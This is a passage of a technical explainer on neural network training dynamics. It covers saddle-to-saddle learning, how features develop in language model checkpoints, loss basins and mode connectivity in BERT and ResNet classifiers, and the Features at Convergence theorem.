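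This is the clearest case in which a mode is a concept. A person can name the animal-or-plant mode, and the network's answers would change without it. But the modes are easy to name because the data is organized as a tree, and the names also depend on the modes having different strengths. The bird-or-fish and tree-or-flower modes have equal strength, so the decomposition could instead return one mode that separates the canary and the oak from the salmon and the rose, and another that separates the canary and the rose from the salmon and the oak. Neither of these has a familiar name, but the network computes the same function with either pair. The hidden layer can't determine which pair to choose, because the solution fixes the hidden values only up to a rotation, and no single neuron has to stand for "animal".

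### Passing by saddles

When the loss pauses, the network is near a saddle rather than in a stable state that holds the concepts learned so far. In the example with strengths 3 and 1, the network has four kinds of fixed point: it has learned neither mode, only the stronger, only the weaker, or both. The first three are saddles because an unlearned mode is at the origin of its own copying problem, where small weights of matching sign grow. During the pause, the network is close to the saddle with only the stronger mode learned, and it leaves once the weaker mode has grown enough to show in the loss.

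The only stable state is the one with both modes learned, so a concept doesn't get an attractor of its own. Like the curve in the copying network, this state is a whole set of weight settings. Each mode is still pulled back to it separately. If someone changes the strength of one mode slightly, keeping its two weights equal, and training continues, the strength returns at a rate of $2s$, by the equation for $p$, independently of the other mode. The stronger mode recovers three times as fast. These separate pulls toward a single attractor are the closest the linear network comes to stable modes that store concepts.

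If the hidden layer has only one neuron, the network can learn only one mode. It learns the stronger mode and stops there, in a stable state. In a wide network, the same function corresponds to a saddle that training passes through.

*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) generalises this observation by treating a layer as a collection of units. A unit can be a hidden neuron, a convolutional kernel (a small filter that slides over an image) or an attention head (a part of a language model that moves information between words). If a narrow network is at a fixed point, and we copy one of its units and divide the outgoing weights between the original and the copy, the output doesn't change and the gradient stays zero. Every fixed point of the narrow network therefore gives a fixed point of the wider one. The new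 fixed point is usually a saddle, because changing the extra unit's weights can lower the loss.

Their second ingredient is the invariant manifold, a set of weight settings that gradient flow never leaves once there. Two units with identical weights receive identical gradients, so they stay identical for the rest of training. A unit whose weights are all zero also stays at zero, provided it outputs zero in that state. In either case the network behaves like a narrower one, and the number of units this narrower network needs is the number of effective units.

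In saddle-to-saddle dynamics, the weights start near a saddle with, say, one effective unit. They move away from it close to a manifold with two effective units, follow that manifold to another saddle, and pause again. Each round adds a mode in a linear network, or a bend in the function the network computes if it uses ReLUs, which are straight lines with one bend.

Zhang and colleagues prove that the embedded fixed points and the invariant manifolds exist in both shallow and deep networks. They prove less about how training moves between the fixed points. For two-layer networks with small weights, they solve a simplified equation for the start of training and show that one direction, or one unit, outgrows the rest. They use heuristic arguments and simulations to argue that the weights then follow the manifold all the way to the next saddle, and that this process repeats. Their account of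 the timing in deep networks is a conjecture. Kumar and Haupt (2025), in *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit*, prove that for a class of networks that includes deep ReLU networks, gradient flow that starts close enough to certain saddles stays near them for a while as the weights that are still small settle in direction. In their experiments, training then moves on to another saddle, but they regard a proof for the whole of training as an open problem.

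The analysis also distinguishes two causes of the pauses. In linear networks, they come from the data, because stronger modes grow faster. In a simplified form of attention, where each unit's effect is quadratic in its incoming weights, they come from random differences in the starting weights. Growth there resembles $\dot v = v^2$, so a unit that starts slightly ahead pulls further ahead. If one unit starts at 0.001 and another at 0.0009, the second is only at about 0.009 when the first reaches 1. These pauses remain even when all the relevant strengths in the data are equal. Adding attention heads shortens them, because the best starting weights are then closer together, while adding hidden neurons to a linear network makes almost no difference. A step in the loss curve can therefore mean that one more head has become active, even if no new concept in the data corresponds to it.

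### When the steps disappear

Learning happens in steps only if the starting weights are close to an invariant manifold with too few effective units for the task. Small random weights meet this condition because they are close to zero. As the random weights get larger, the pauses shorten, although the network may still learn simpler solutions first. Large random weights generally give a smooth loss curve, but large weights can also produce steps if they are arranged in only a few directions. When Zhang and colleagues started linear networks this way, the loss dropped at once, paused, then dropped again. If all the modes have equal strength, a linear network learns them together after a single initial wait. Tanh networks probably don't go from saddle to saddle in general, because the aligned weights they develop early on don't form an invariant manifold.

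Having many modes blurs the steps as well. Martin, Bach and Biroli (2026), in *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks*, let the number of inputs, hidden neurons and outputs grow in proportion, so that the number of modes grows too. With very small starting weights, training has two phases. First, the directions of the network's map turn towards those of the task, while the strengths and the loss stay where they started. Then the strengths rise, strongest first. If $\rho$ measures the size of the starting weights, then at time $t = c\,\ln(1/\rho)$ the network has learned the modes with strengths above

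$$\frac{1}{2c},$$

as far as the hidden layer has room for them. This agrees with the formula for a single mode, in which the waiting time is roughly $\ln(1/p_0)$ divided by $2s$. But when the strengths fill a continuous range, the threshold sweeps down through them without a break, and the separate steps merge into a smooth decline. A smooth loss curve is therefore compatible with thousands of features that each appear quite suddenly.

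A network can also learn several features in one step. Rawal and DeWeese (2026), in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, study how long a deep network takes to leave its first saddle. The time depends on how many layers start with small weights, of size $\varepsilon$. With one such layer, the time doesn't grow as $\varepsilon$ shrinks. With two, it grows like $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$, and with $r \ge 3$ it grows like $\varepsilon^{-(r-2)}$. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$, these factors are about 5 for two layers, 100 for three and 10,000 for four. Their target is a sum of several nonlinear features of the input, and the network has one output. Near the saddle, the network responds only to the correlation between that output and the inputs, which is a single vector. All the features contribute to this vector, so they start to grow together, in proportions that the task fixes in advance.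 The result covers only the first escape, so it doesn't show whether the network separates the features later.

These results assume gradient flow. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (Corlouer, Semler and colleagues, 2026) adds minibatch noise. In its experiments, SGD learned the modes in the same order as gradient flow but took longer over each. The noise along a mode was largest while the network was still learning it. As in the copying network, the end of training depends on the targets. If the targets are exact, each mode settles at the strength gradient flow would give it. If they contain random errors, the strength roughly follows a Boltzmann distribution, in which settings with a higher loss are exponentially less likely. The derivation assumes that the layers are balanced and aligned with the modes, though experiments without this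 assumption agreed qualitatively. In this setting, a network can keep a concept while its weights continue to move, because the noise only makes the concept slightly stronger or weaker.

### Following features through a language model's training

Researchers have no list of a language model's modes to check against, so they have to find its features first. A common tool is the sparse autoencoder, which learns a large dictionary of directions in activation space such that each activation is approximately the sum of a few of them. Separate dictionaries for two checkpoints would be hard to match up, so a crosscoder learns one dictionary for several checkpoints at once. Each entry is active on the same words at every checkpoint but has its own direction at each. The length of that direction shows how strongly the feature is present, and it is close to zero where the feature is absent.

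Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, trained crosscoders on Pythia, a family of language models released with 154 checkpoints each. They used 32 checkpoints from across training and the middle layers of two models, with 160 million and 6.9 billion parameters. Some features were already present in the random starting weights. These weakened and recovered around step 128, then slowly decayed. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000 of 143,000, some appearing abruptly and others gradually.

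Most of the features that formed during training were present in more than 60% of the checkpoints, where a feature counts as present if the length of its direction exceeds a fixed threshold. For features that formed after the earliest steps, 60% is close to the maximum, because 11 of the 32 checkpoints come from the first 512 steps. A feature that first appears at step 1,000 can be present in at most 21 checkpoints, or 66%, so it must last nearly to the end of training to pass 60%. However, the later checkpoints are thousands of steps apart, so a feature could have vanished and returned between two of them without being detected.

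The directions were less stable than the features. Around step 1,000, most features turned almost at right angles to their old directions, about the angle expected between two unrelated directions in a space of hundreds of dimensions. After that they turned slowly, and their final directions still resembled those from just after step 1,000. A feature can thus remain recognisable by the words that activate it while the network changes the direction that represents it. Similarly, the solution of the linear network does not determine the rotation of the hidden layer.

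Ge and colleagues had another language model rate the complexity of 100 features, and the more complex ones tended to peak later. This loosely resembles learning broad distinctions first, but the correlation was only 0.31, so timing accounts for about a tenth of the variation in complexity. Timing differed more clearly between known types of feature. Features that respond to the previous word piece arose mostly between steps 1,000 and 5,000, and induction features, which recognise a repeated sequence and help the model continue it, mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000.

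But a concept has to affect the output, and a feature can be present without doing so. In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) measured how features affect subject-verb agreement, the rule behind "the dogs bark" and "the dog barks". They compared three checkpoints at a time from models with about a billion parameters. For each feature, they estimated how much the model's preference for the correct verb would fall if the feature were set to zero, then calculated each checkpoint's share of the total effect. A feature with shares of 0, 1 and 0 affects this preference only at the middle checkpoint.

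In Pythia, accuracy rose from near chance to over 90% between 128 million and 4 billion tokens, when training was only 1.4% complete. The sharp turn that Ge and colleagues found at step 1,000, or about 2 billion tokens, falls within this period. Most of the features with large effects at 4 billion tokens still mattered at the end of training, after 286 billion tokens. Many others mattered at only one of these two checkpoints, even though accuracy hardly changed between them. A feature that detects compound nouns in scientific writing had all its effect at 4 billion tokens, while one that detects prepositions had 99% of its effect at the end. A detector for the word "woman" faded and then partly returned, with 55%, 10% and 34% of its effect at 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens.

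Detectors for grammatical classes tended to replace detectors for particular word pieces. A second model, OLMo, showed a similar trend over a much longer training run of 3 trillion tokens. In BLOOM, a multilingual model, Bayazit and colleagues found separate features for some languages early in training and more shared features later, especially among languages written in the Latin alphabet.

These findings are compatible with the high persistence that Ge and colleagues report, because that study counts features that are present and this one counts features that matter for a task. A feature can lose its effect on verbs and still help with something else. Bayazit and colleagues also caution that their results depend on the choice of checkpoints, and that their gradient-based estimates don't guarantee a causal effect. Still, the turnover differs from the simplest linear network, in which a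 learned mode never fades. A linear network with too few hidden neurons might be a better comparison. If it learns a weak mode first, it is at a saddle, and it loses that mode once a stronger one grows. Such competition is plausible in language models, which seem to use superposition to hold more features than they have dimensions, but neither study tests for it.

If some concepts stay, does training have to keep maintaining them? Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, followed 12 linguistic properties, such as part of speech, through 19 checkpoints of two Pythia models. At each checkpoint they trained a linear classifier or regression, called a probe, to predict each property from the activations. They computed the gradient of the loss with respect to the activations and measured the fraction of its squared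 length that lies in the directions the probe uses. If those directions make up 1% of the dimensions but contain 4% of the squared length, the score is $\log_2 4 = 2$. Subtracting the score of a probe trained on random labels gives what they call Concept Energy.

The probes usually improved steadily throughout training. Concept Energy typically peaked early, and its first clear peak came before the probe's steepest improvement for 11 of the 12 properties in one model and 9 in the other. Concept Energy then fell but stayed above zero for part of speech and most of the other categories. For several of the word-frequency properties, it rose again late in training. Wang and colleagues suggest that concepts may need continual reinforcement.

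That is possible, but Concept Energy can't show it. Squaring the gradients removes their signs, so opposing gradients add up instead of cancelling. If a network uses part of speech to predict the next word, its loss will be sensitive to the directions that encode part of speech on almost every sentence, whether or not the concept would fade without further training.

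## Do different basins of the loss hold different learned features?

Different basins sometimes hold different learned features. Two text classifiers trained on the same data can end up in different basins and use different strategies, one relying on grammar and the other on matching words. But two networks that compute exactly the same function can also have a loss barrier between them, and networks in a single basin can get different examples right.

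### Why solutions are rarely isolated

In the copying network, two weights have to satisfy one equation, $ab = 1$, which leaves one degree of freedom. We can count the same way for larger networks. ResNet-18, a common image classifier, has about 11 million weights. Requiring exact values for its ten class scores on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images gives 500,000 equations. If these equations are independent and have a solution, the solutions form a surface (a manifold) with more than 10 million dimensions. This count doesn't apply to a language model, because it can't fit its data exactly, but its symmetries still give it many equivalent weight settings.

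One of these symmetries swaps hidden neurons. If two neurons in a layer trade places, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, the next layer receives the same sum as before. A layer of 512 neurons has 512! orderings, a number with 1,167 digits, and the network computes the same function with any of them.

Swapping neurons can put a loss barrier between two networks that compute the same function. For example, the task might be to output $|x|$ using a network with two ReLU neurons. The network's output is $b_1\,\mathrm{ReLU}(a_1x) + b_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(a_2x)$, where ReLU keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. In network A, the first neuron handles positive inputs and the second handles negative ones, with $a_1 = 1$, $a_2 = -1$ and $b_1 = b_2 = 1$. Network B has the neurons swapped, so $a_1 = -1$ and $a_2 = 1$.

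As a formula, the loss barrier between two weight settings is

$$B(\theta_A,\theta_B) = \max_{0\le\alpha\le 1}\Big[L\big((1-\alpha)\theta_A+\alpha\theta_B\big) - (1-\alpha)\,L(\theta_A) - \alpha\, L(\theta_B)\Big],$$

where $\alpha$ is the fraction of the way from A to B. Here both ends have zero loss. Along the line, the incoming weights shrink to zero and then grow with the opposite sign, so the output is $|1-2\alpha|\,|x|$. Halfway, the network outputs zero for every input. With half the squared error as the loss and inputs with a mean square of 1, the barrier is 0.5, which is the loss of a network that has learned nothing. Yet A and B have the same two features. A barrier is therefore no evidence of different features until someone has ruled out a mere difference in the order of the neurons.

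### Curved paths, then straight ones

In 2018, Draxler and colleagues and Garipov and colleagues found curves of nearly constant loss between separately trained networks. Researchers call this mode connectivity, with "mode" in the sense of a low region of the loss. One way to find such a curve is to fix the two networks as its ends, put a third weight setting $\theta_m$ between them, and define

$$\gamma(t) = (1-t)^2\,\theta_A + 2t(1-t)\,\theta_m + t^2\,\theta_B .$$

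Gradient descent then adjusts $\theta_m$ to lower the loss along the whole curve.

Spare neurons are one reason a zero-loss path can exist between two solutions. With only two neurons, no such path joins A and B in the $|x|$ example, because each incoming weight would have to pass through zero. If we add a third neuron with an outgoing weight of zero, we can give it the same incoming weight as the first neuron without changing the output, then gradually shift the first neuron's outgoing weight to it. The first neuron is now idle, so we can change its incoming weight from 1 to −1 and let it take over from the second in the same way. We can then change the idle second neuron's incoming weight from −1 to 1 and let it take over from the spare, and the loss stays at zero throughout. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (Yunis, 2026) describes a general version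 of this argument, in which theorists move one solution into the excess capacity and then bring in the other.

Straight paths between trained networks need more, and sharing the early part of training is often enough. In 2020, Frankle and colleagues trained one network briefly, made two copies, and trained each to the end with a different random order of minibatches. If they made the copies late enough, there was no barrier along the straight path between the finished networks. Zhou, Yang and colleagues report in *Going Beyond Linear Mode Connectivity* (2023) that five epochs of shared training are enough for two image classifiers, ResNet-20 and VGG-16, on CIFAR-10. In *Landscaping Linear Mode Connectivity* (2024), Singh, Adilova and colleagues put the usual requirement at around 10% of training.

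Singh and colleagues also measured error along the line between two ResNet-20 copies throughout training. When the copies split at the random start, a wide ridge of high error separated them for the rest of training. When they split after one or two epochs, a lower ridge formed within another 10 to 20 epochs and stayed. After 15 shared epochs, only a bump remained. The order of neurons may explain part of this. In the $|x|$ example, the random start can determine which neuron handles positive inputs, and copies made after that point use the same neuron for them.

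Yunis reports that the copies finish about as far from each other as each is from the point where they split, so they are more than slight variations of the same network. Their weight matrices still share a few of their strongest singular vectors. Networks without a shared start have neither this overlap nor the straight connection.

For networks with no shared start, Entezari and colleagues conjectured in 2021 that the order of neurons accounts for the barriers. If we permute the neurons of one network suitably, the barrier should disappear. A year later, Ainsworth and colleagues tested this with a method called Git Re-Basin. One version of it searches for the permutation $\pi$ that minimises

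$$\|\theta_A - \pi(\theta_B)\|^2 ,$$

and another lines up the neurons' activations instead. The barrier between separately trained ResNets on CIFAR-10 vanished, but the networks had to be very wide. *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (2025) puts the necessary width at 32 times the normal one for ResNet-20 and 4 times for VGG-16. Kiss, Muntag and colleagues (2026), in *BUMP*, still found large barriers in ResNet-20 at normal and double width, even after matching. Moreover, *Do We Really Need Permutations?* finds that widening alone steadily improves the average of two networks, until it performs as well as the originals with no matching at all.

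So whether a barrier exists depends partly on width. If two ordinary ResNet-20s had a barrier between them because they learned different features, then widening both would have to make them learn the same features. That's possible, since wider networks may learn a fuller set, but a simpler explanation is that narrow networks are harder to align.

Transformers, the architecture of most language models, have further symmetries. Their layers all read from and add to one shared vector. With a suitable form of normalisation, we can rotate this vector and adjust each layer so that the network's function stays the same. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, point out that permutations alone often leave a barrier. They searched over rotations as well as reorderings of neurons and attention heads, and found straight paths with little or no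 barrier between separately trained vision transformers and between separately trained GPT-2 models. One of their methods trains the alignment to lower the task loss, and some of their alignments only approximately preserve each network's function. These experiments don't test whether the connected models use the same strategy. *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures* (2025) reports straight connections between models that send each input to a few of many subnetworks, after an algorithm matches up the subnetworks.

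How high should a barrier be? Singh and colleagues derive an approximation for the excess loss at a fraction $\alpha$ of the way:

$$\frac{\alpha(1-\alpha)}{2}\;\Delta^{\!\top}\big[\alpha H_A + (1-\alpha)H_B\big]\,\Delta ,$$

where $\Delta = \theta_B - \theta_A$ and $H_A$ and $H_B$ are the Hessians at the two ends. It came fairly close for the ResNet-20 copies. In the copying network, it gives 0.037 for the barrier between (1, 1) and (2.06, 0.49), four times the true value of 0.009. The formula involves only distance and curvature, so any link between barriers and features has to come from experiments.

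### Text classifiers with two strategies

In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022), Juneja, Bansal and colleagues looked for this link in BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. They used 100 copies that McCoy and colleagues had fine-tuned, or trained further, on MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs where the task is to decide whether the first sentence entails the second. All the copies started from the same pretrained weights and used the same data. They differed only in the random seed, which set the order of the data and the starting weights of the final classification layer.

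A classifier that only checks for shared words will wrongly predict that "The dog chased the cat" entails "The cat chased the dog". HANS is a diagnostic test made of sentence pairs on which shortcuts like this fail. Juneja and colleagues took the five best and five worst classifiers on the word-overlap part of HANS and measured the ordinary MNLI loss along the lines between their weights. They found loss barriers between good and bad classifiers but none within either group. The barriers appeared in the loss on ordinary sentences, even though the two groups differed clearly only on unusual ones.

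To sort all 100 classifiers, they needed a stricter measure than the barrier. Suppose the loss at five points along a line is 1.0, 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 and 1.0. It never exceeds the loss at the ends, so the barrier is zero, although there is a ridge in the middle with a height of 0.4. The convexity gap is the largest barrier on any part of the line:

$$CG(\theta_A,\theta_B) = \max_{0\le\beta,\gamma\le 1} B(\theta_\beta,\theta_\gamma), \qquad \theta_\beta = (1-\beta)\theta_A + \beta\theta_B .$$

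They estimated the gap for each pair of classifiers from 11 points on the line and 512 examples, then used an algorithm to group classifiers with small gaps between them. The algorithm put 12 classifiers in one cluster and the other 88 in another. They repeated the procedure on two other tasks, recognising duplicate questions (QQP) and recognising grammatical sentences (CoLA). The diagnostic test for QQP contains questions with reordered words, and the one for CoLA contains sentences from unfamiliar sources.

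| Task and measure | Test | Larger cluster | Smaller cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, accuracy | Ordinary | 0.844 | 0.839 |
| | Word overlap in HANS | 0.301 | 0.096 |
| QQP, F1 score | Ordinary | 0.879 | 0.872 |
| | Reordered words | 0.436 | 0.424 |
| CoLA, Matthews correlation | Ordinary | 0.601 | 0.600 |
| | Unfamiliar sources | 0.537 | 0.576 |

All three measures have a maximum of 1. On MNLI, the clusters are half a percentage point apart on the ordinary test and 20 points apart on HANS. The classifiers in the smaller cluster seem to treat a sentence as an unordered set of words. Those in the larger cluster use its structure, but they also take shortcuts, such as predicting that a sentence entails any clause inside it. ("If the dog barked, the cat ran" doesn't entail "The dog barked".) The smaller cluster tends to do better on pairs like this one, so the larger cluster isn't simply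 better. The larger cluster also scores only 30% on the word-overlap test, where guessing would score 50%, so its classifiers don't use grammar reliably.

Juneja and colleagues tested whether the word-matching classifiers sit at sharper minima, and found that sharpness predicted the HANS score poorly. They measured sharpness as how far the loss could rise inside a tiny box around the weights, not as the top eigenvalue of the Hessian. A classifier's position relative to the two clusters predicted the score much better. Its correlation with the score had an absolute value of 0.65 even when they halved the number of examples, compared with 0.49 for the plain barrier.

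Two other explanations are harder to dismiss. The straight-line distance between the weights also predicted the HANS score very well, so the barriers may be a by-product of distance, as the formula above suggests. On QQP, ordinary performance separates the clusters better than the diagnostic test does, with cluster averages 7 standard deviations apart compared with 2.4. Juneja and colleagues acknowledge that the reordered questions may not capture the real difference between those clusters. The result on CoLA depends on a single classifier out of 48, so it is very weak evidence.

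Matching the neurons removed none of the barriers, so neuron order probably doesn't explain them, though the search could have missed a better permutation. But the clusters depend on the set-up. RoBERTa, which has the same architecture as BERT but longer pretraining, did better on HANS and showed no clear clusters. In BERT, the clusters mostly disappeared when training adjusted only the final layer first, then the whole network.

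### Are the runs trapped?

Juneja and colleagues compared the QQP classifiers at three stages of fine-tuning to test whether the word-matching ones just needed more training. Some classifiers near the boundary drifted from the smaller cluster to the larger one, but those near the middle of either cluster moved closer to its centre. The researchers conclude that the basins are separate local minima that trap training runs.

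This is the closest the experiment comes to showing an attractor. The step size fell steadily over the three epochs, which would slow a run but wouldn't move it towards the centre of its cluster. A direct test would be to push a finished classifier out of its basin, resume training at a constant step size and check whether it returns.

Their search for curved paths is evidence against the basins being separate minima in the strict sense. They easily found a path with nearly constant MNLI loss between a classifier that matches words and one that uses structure. The HANS loss rose partway along the path, so the networks there handled word overlap badly while doing equally well on MNLI. A run could leave the smaller basin along this path with almost no increase in MNLI loss, but gradient descent isn't pushed along a flat path. Runs can therefore stay in different regions for a whole training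 schedule even if no loss barrier surrounds either region.

### Image classifiers with planted cues

The BERT study depended on whatever strategies the seeds happened to produce. In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2023) used the training data to control which strategy each network learned. They added a box of 3 × 3 pixels to CIFAR-10 images, in a position that indicated the class. A ResNet-18 trained on these images learned to rely on the box, which is easier than recognising the object. A second ResNet-18, trained on the plain images, learned to use their content.

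They define a network's mechanism by what it ignores. An intervention changes one attribute of the input, such as the position of the box, and leaves the rest alone. A network is invariant to an intervention if its average loss stays the same. Writing $\mathcal I(\theta)$ for the set of interventions to which the network is invariant, two networks are mechanistically similar if

$$\mathcal I(\theta_1) = \mathcal I(\theta_2).$$

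Moving the box at random ruined the first network's accuracy and left the second's unchanged, so the two are dissimilar. Both do well on images with the box, because the second network can ignore it. Performance collapsed on the straight line between them, even after neuron matching, but Lubana and colleagues easily found a quadratic curve without a barrier. The network changes from one cue to the other along that curve with hardly any effect on the ordinary loss. They also state, citing earlier theorems, that with enough spare capacity some low-loss path always exists, even between networks with completely different mechanisms.

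They then conjecture that two networks must be mechanistically dissimilar if no straight low-loss path joins them, even after allowing for symmetries. They say in the abstract that they demonstrate this, but in the main text they present it as a conjecture, supported by experiments and an analysis of a simplified network with one hidden layer. In one experiment, they trained networks on images with the box and fine-tuned them on images without it. With small or medium steps, the fine-tuned network usually stayed connected to the original by a straight path and still relied on the box. With large steps, a barrier appeared between them and the fine-tuned network stopped relying on the box.

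They turned this into a training method that adds two terms to the loss. One raises a barrier between the new network and the old one, and the other makes the network's internal values similar with and without the box. The table shows accuracies after fine-tuning on 2,500 clean images, for networks originally trained on data with the box in 60% of images.

| Test images | Ordinary fine-tuning, medium steps | With the two added terms |
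|---|---|---|
| No box | 75.7% | 74.1% |
| Box in the right position | 98.4% | 71.5% |
| Box in a random position | 23.6% | 73.4% |
| Box kept, image replaced | 83.4% | 8.8% |

After ordinary fine-tuning, the network still followed the box when the image showed something else. With the added terms, its answers matched the box only about 10% of the time, the rate expected from guessing if it ignores the box. Both terms were necessary. The barrier term pushes the network towards a different mechanism, and the second term determines which one, so knowing that a network is on the far side of a barrier doesn't tell us which features it uses.

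The conjecture is also hard to refute. Separately trained ResNet-20s of normal width have barriers between them that permutation matching fails to remove, so under the conjecture they should differ in mechanism. If someone tested them and found no difference, a defender could reply that the search had missed a permutation that removes the barrier, or that the test had used too few interventions.

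Two networks can use different features and still share a basin. Suppose a network with a single linear layer has two inputs that are always equal, and its task is to output their common value. The weights (1, 0) solve the task using only the first input, and (0, 1) using only the second. Every point on the line between them is also a perfect solution, so they are in the same basin. Lubana and colleagues note this possibility and suggest that different mechanisms can have a straight low-loss path between them only if they are about equally complex.

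Lubana and colleagues had to change the data to get two mechanisms, but Yunis got both from one dataset, in which each image joins a handwritten digit to a CIFAR-10 photograph and either half reveals the class. Networks trained in the ordinary way rely only on the digits. Yunis trained a series of networks, using the singular vectors of earlier ones to restrict the gradient of each new one, and the later networks came to rely heavily on the photographs. Weights that use the photographs, the harder feature, therefore exist, but ordinary training doesn't reach them. In language modelling, where the features weren't deliberately built into the data, groups of networks trained with several of his methods for making networks differ did no better on unfamiliar text than a group trained in the ordinary way with different seeds.

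### What networks in one basin have in common

Loss is a single number, so two networks could have a flat line between them for reasons unrelated to their internal features. Zhou and colleagues therefore looked inside the networks. Let $f^{(\ell)}(\theta)$ be the activations in layer $\ell$ for a given input. Two networks have layerwise linear feature connectivity if, in every layer and for every $\alpha$ between 0 and 1,

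$$c\, f^{(\ell)}\big((1-\alpha)\theta_A+\alpha\theta_B\big) = (1-\alpha)\,f^{(\ell)}(\theta_A) + \alpha\, f^{(\ell)}(\theta_B)$$

for some positive number $c$. Averaging the weights then has the same effect as averaging the activations, apart from their overall size. The $|x|$ example fails this test. For the input 1, the hidden values are (1, 0) in A and (0, 1) in B, with an average of (½, ½), but the network halfway between them has hidden values of (0, 0).

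Zhou and colleagues tested several architectures on three image datasets. The property held approximately in nearly all layers of networks with a straight connection, whether the connection came from a shared start or from neuron matching. It didn't hold for separately trained networks without matching.

If the property holds in the output layer, two networks with low error also have low error along the line between them. When both networks give the correct class the highest score, that class also has the highest score in any weighted average of their outputs. The average can therefore be wrong only on inputs where at least one network is wrong. If each network has an error rate of at most $\varepsilon$, the error along the line is at most $2\varepsilon$, or 10% for two networks with 5% error.

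The equation doesn't require the two networks to have the same features. Zhou and colleagues checked that the activations of A and B pointed in clearly different directions. For example, a position in a layer could respond to fur in one network and to both fur and whiskers in the other, and the average would respond to whiskers half as strongly as the second network does. So a basin can contain networks with different features, as long as those features average without interfering.

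Networks in one basin also make different errors. Yunis split single training runs into many copies, more than 300 for one small network. If the split came late enough, nearly every random mixture of the finished copies had a lower training loss than the copies themselves. Yet all the copies were right together on only a small share of the training examples. With many networks, this overlap can be small even when each one is accurate. If 50 networks each get 90% of the examples right and make their errors independently, all 50 will be right together on only 0.5% of them. The low overlap rules out identical functions but doesn't show that the networks learned different features.

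Basins can also contain better strategies than the ones training finds. Juneja and colleagues found that the HANS loss was much lower in the middle of the line between two of the word-matching BERT classifiers than at the ends. Kiss and colleagues found a smaller effect of this kind in ResNet-20s at 16 times the normal width. After they matched two networks, moving one 10% of the way towards the other raised its test accuracy by an average of 0.18 percentage points. A step towards a random point at the same distance gave no gain, so the improvement came from something specific to the other network's weights.

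### One label for a whole network

The BERT experiment on MNLI is the best evidence that a basin can correspond to something learned, in this case a strategy for a whole task. The classifiers fall into two clusters, so knowing which cluster a classifier is in answers one yes-or-no question about it. A language model may have thousands of features, and we would need one such answer for each feature to list which ones it has.

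There doesn't seem to be a separate basin for every combination of features. If there were, any two networks that differed in even one feature would have a barrier between them. But wide networks from separate runs can share a basin after matching, even though their activations still differ. Barriers seem to appear when networks differ in ways that don't average well, and many features can evidently be gained or lost without causing one.

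A run may stay in one basin, apart from oscillating across the valley when its steps are large, but the curved paths show that it can be possible to leave a basin without raising the loss. If we treat the whole connected set of low-loss weights as the attractor, rather than a single basin, it contains both the ResNet-18 that follows the box and the one that ignores it, so knowing that training had settled there wouldn't tell us whether the network could recognise a cat.

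## Does convergence determine which features a network ends up with?

Convergence limits which features a network can have, but usually doesn't fully determine them. When training with weight decay converges, every weight matrix satisfies an exact equation that links it to the network's remaining errors. Networks with different features can satisfy this equation on the same data, and separate runs often learn different features. For instance, small networks trained on modular addition tend to learn periodic features, but the periods vary with the random seed.

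### What a resting point implies

Take any weight matrix $W$ in a network. For training example $i$, it multiplies a vector of activations $h_i$ and passes the result $Wh_i$ to the rest of the network. Let $\delta_i$ be the gradient of that example's loss with respect to $Wh_i$. Weight decay of strength $\lambda$ adds $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|W\|^2$ to the loss, so over $n$ examples the gradient with respect to $W$ is

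$$\lambda W + \frac1n \sum_i \delta_i h_i^\top .$$

At a fixed point this is zero, and therefore

$$W = -\frac{1}{n\lambda}\sum_i \delta_i h_i^\top .$$

The matrix is a sum of the inputs it received, each paired with the change in output that would still lower the loss. Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues (2025), in *The Features at Convergence Theorem*, multiply both sides by $W^\top$ on the left. By the chain rule, $W^\top\delta_i$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's input. Writing $g_i$ for this gradient gives the theorem:

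$$W^\top W = -\frac{1}{n\lambda}\sum_i g_i h_i^\top .$$

The left side describes how strongly the layer responds to each direction in its input, because $\|Wv\|^2 = v^\top W^\top W v$ for any direction $v$. The proof assumes that weight decay is above zero, that $W$ affects the network only through the product $Wh$, and that the gradient with respect to $W$ is zero, whether or not the weights are at a minimum.

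In the copying network, weight decay replaces the curve of solutions with two points. Setting both gradients to zero gives $a^2 = b^2 = 1-\lambda$, so with $\lambda = 0.01$ the weights end at about (0.995, 0.995) or (-0.995, -0.995). The network then outputs $0.99x$ instead of $x$, and the gradient from the remaining 1% error balances the weight decay. For the first layer, the right side of the theorem is $(1-ab)\,ab/\lambda = 0.01 \times 0.99/0.01 = 0.99$, which equals $a^2$.

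But the origin is also a fixed point, and both sides are zero there. Similarly, in the linear network with two modes of strengths 3 and 1, each mode's squared weight at a fixed point is either $s-\lambda$ or zero, so the theorem holds whether the network has learned both modes, one or neither. The theorem links a network's features to its remaining errors, but we can't use it to predict which features training will find.

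The theorem also covers only the directions that a layer reads, not how the layer divides them among its neurons. Rotating the layer's output by any rotation $Q$ changes $W$ to $QW$ but leaves $W^\top W$ unchanged, because $Q^\top Q = I$.

The theorem's premise can't hold in the normalised layers of many modern networks. In these layers, the gradient of the original loss is perpendicular to $W$, while weight decay shrinks $W$ toward zero along its own direction, so the two can cancel only at $W = 0$. In Defazio's ResNet-50, only the finite size of the training steps kept the weights in these layers from shrinking.

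### The Neural Feature Ansatz

Before the theorem, Radhakrishnan and colleagues had proposed a similar equation based on experiments. Their Neural Feature Ansatz is the conjecture that

$$W^\top W \propto \Big[\frac1n\sum_i (\nabla_h f_i)(\nabla_h f_i)^\top\Big]^s ,$$

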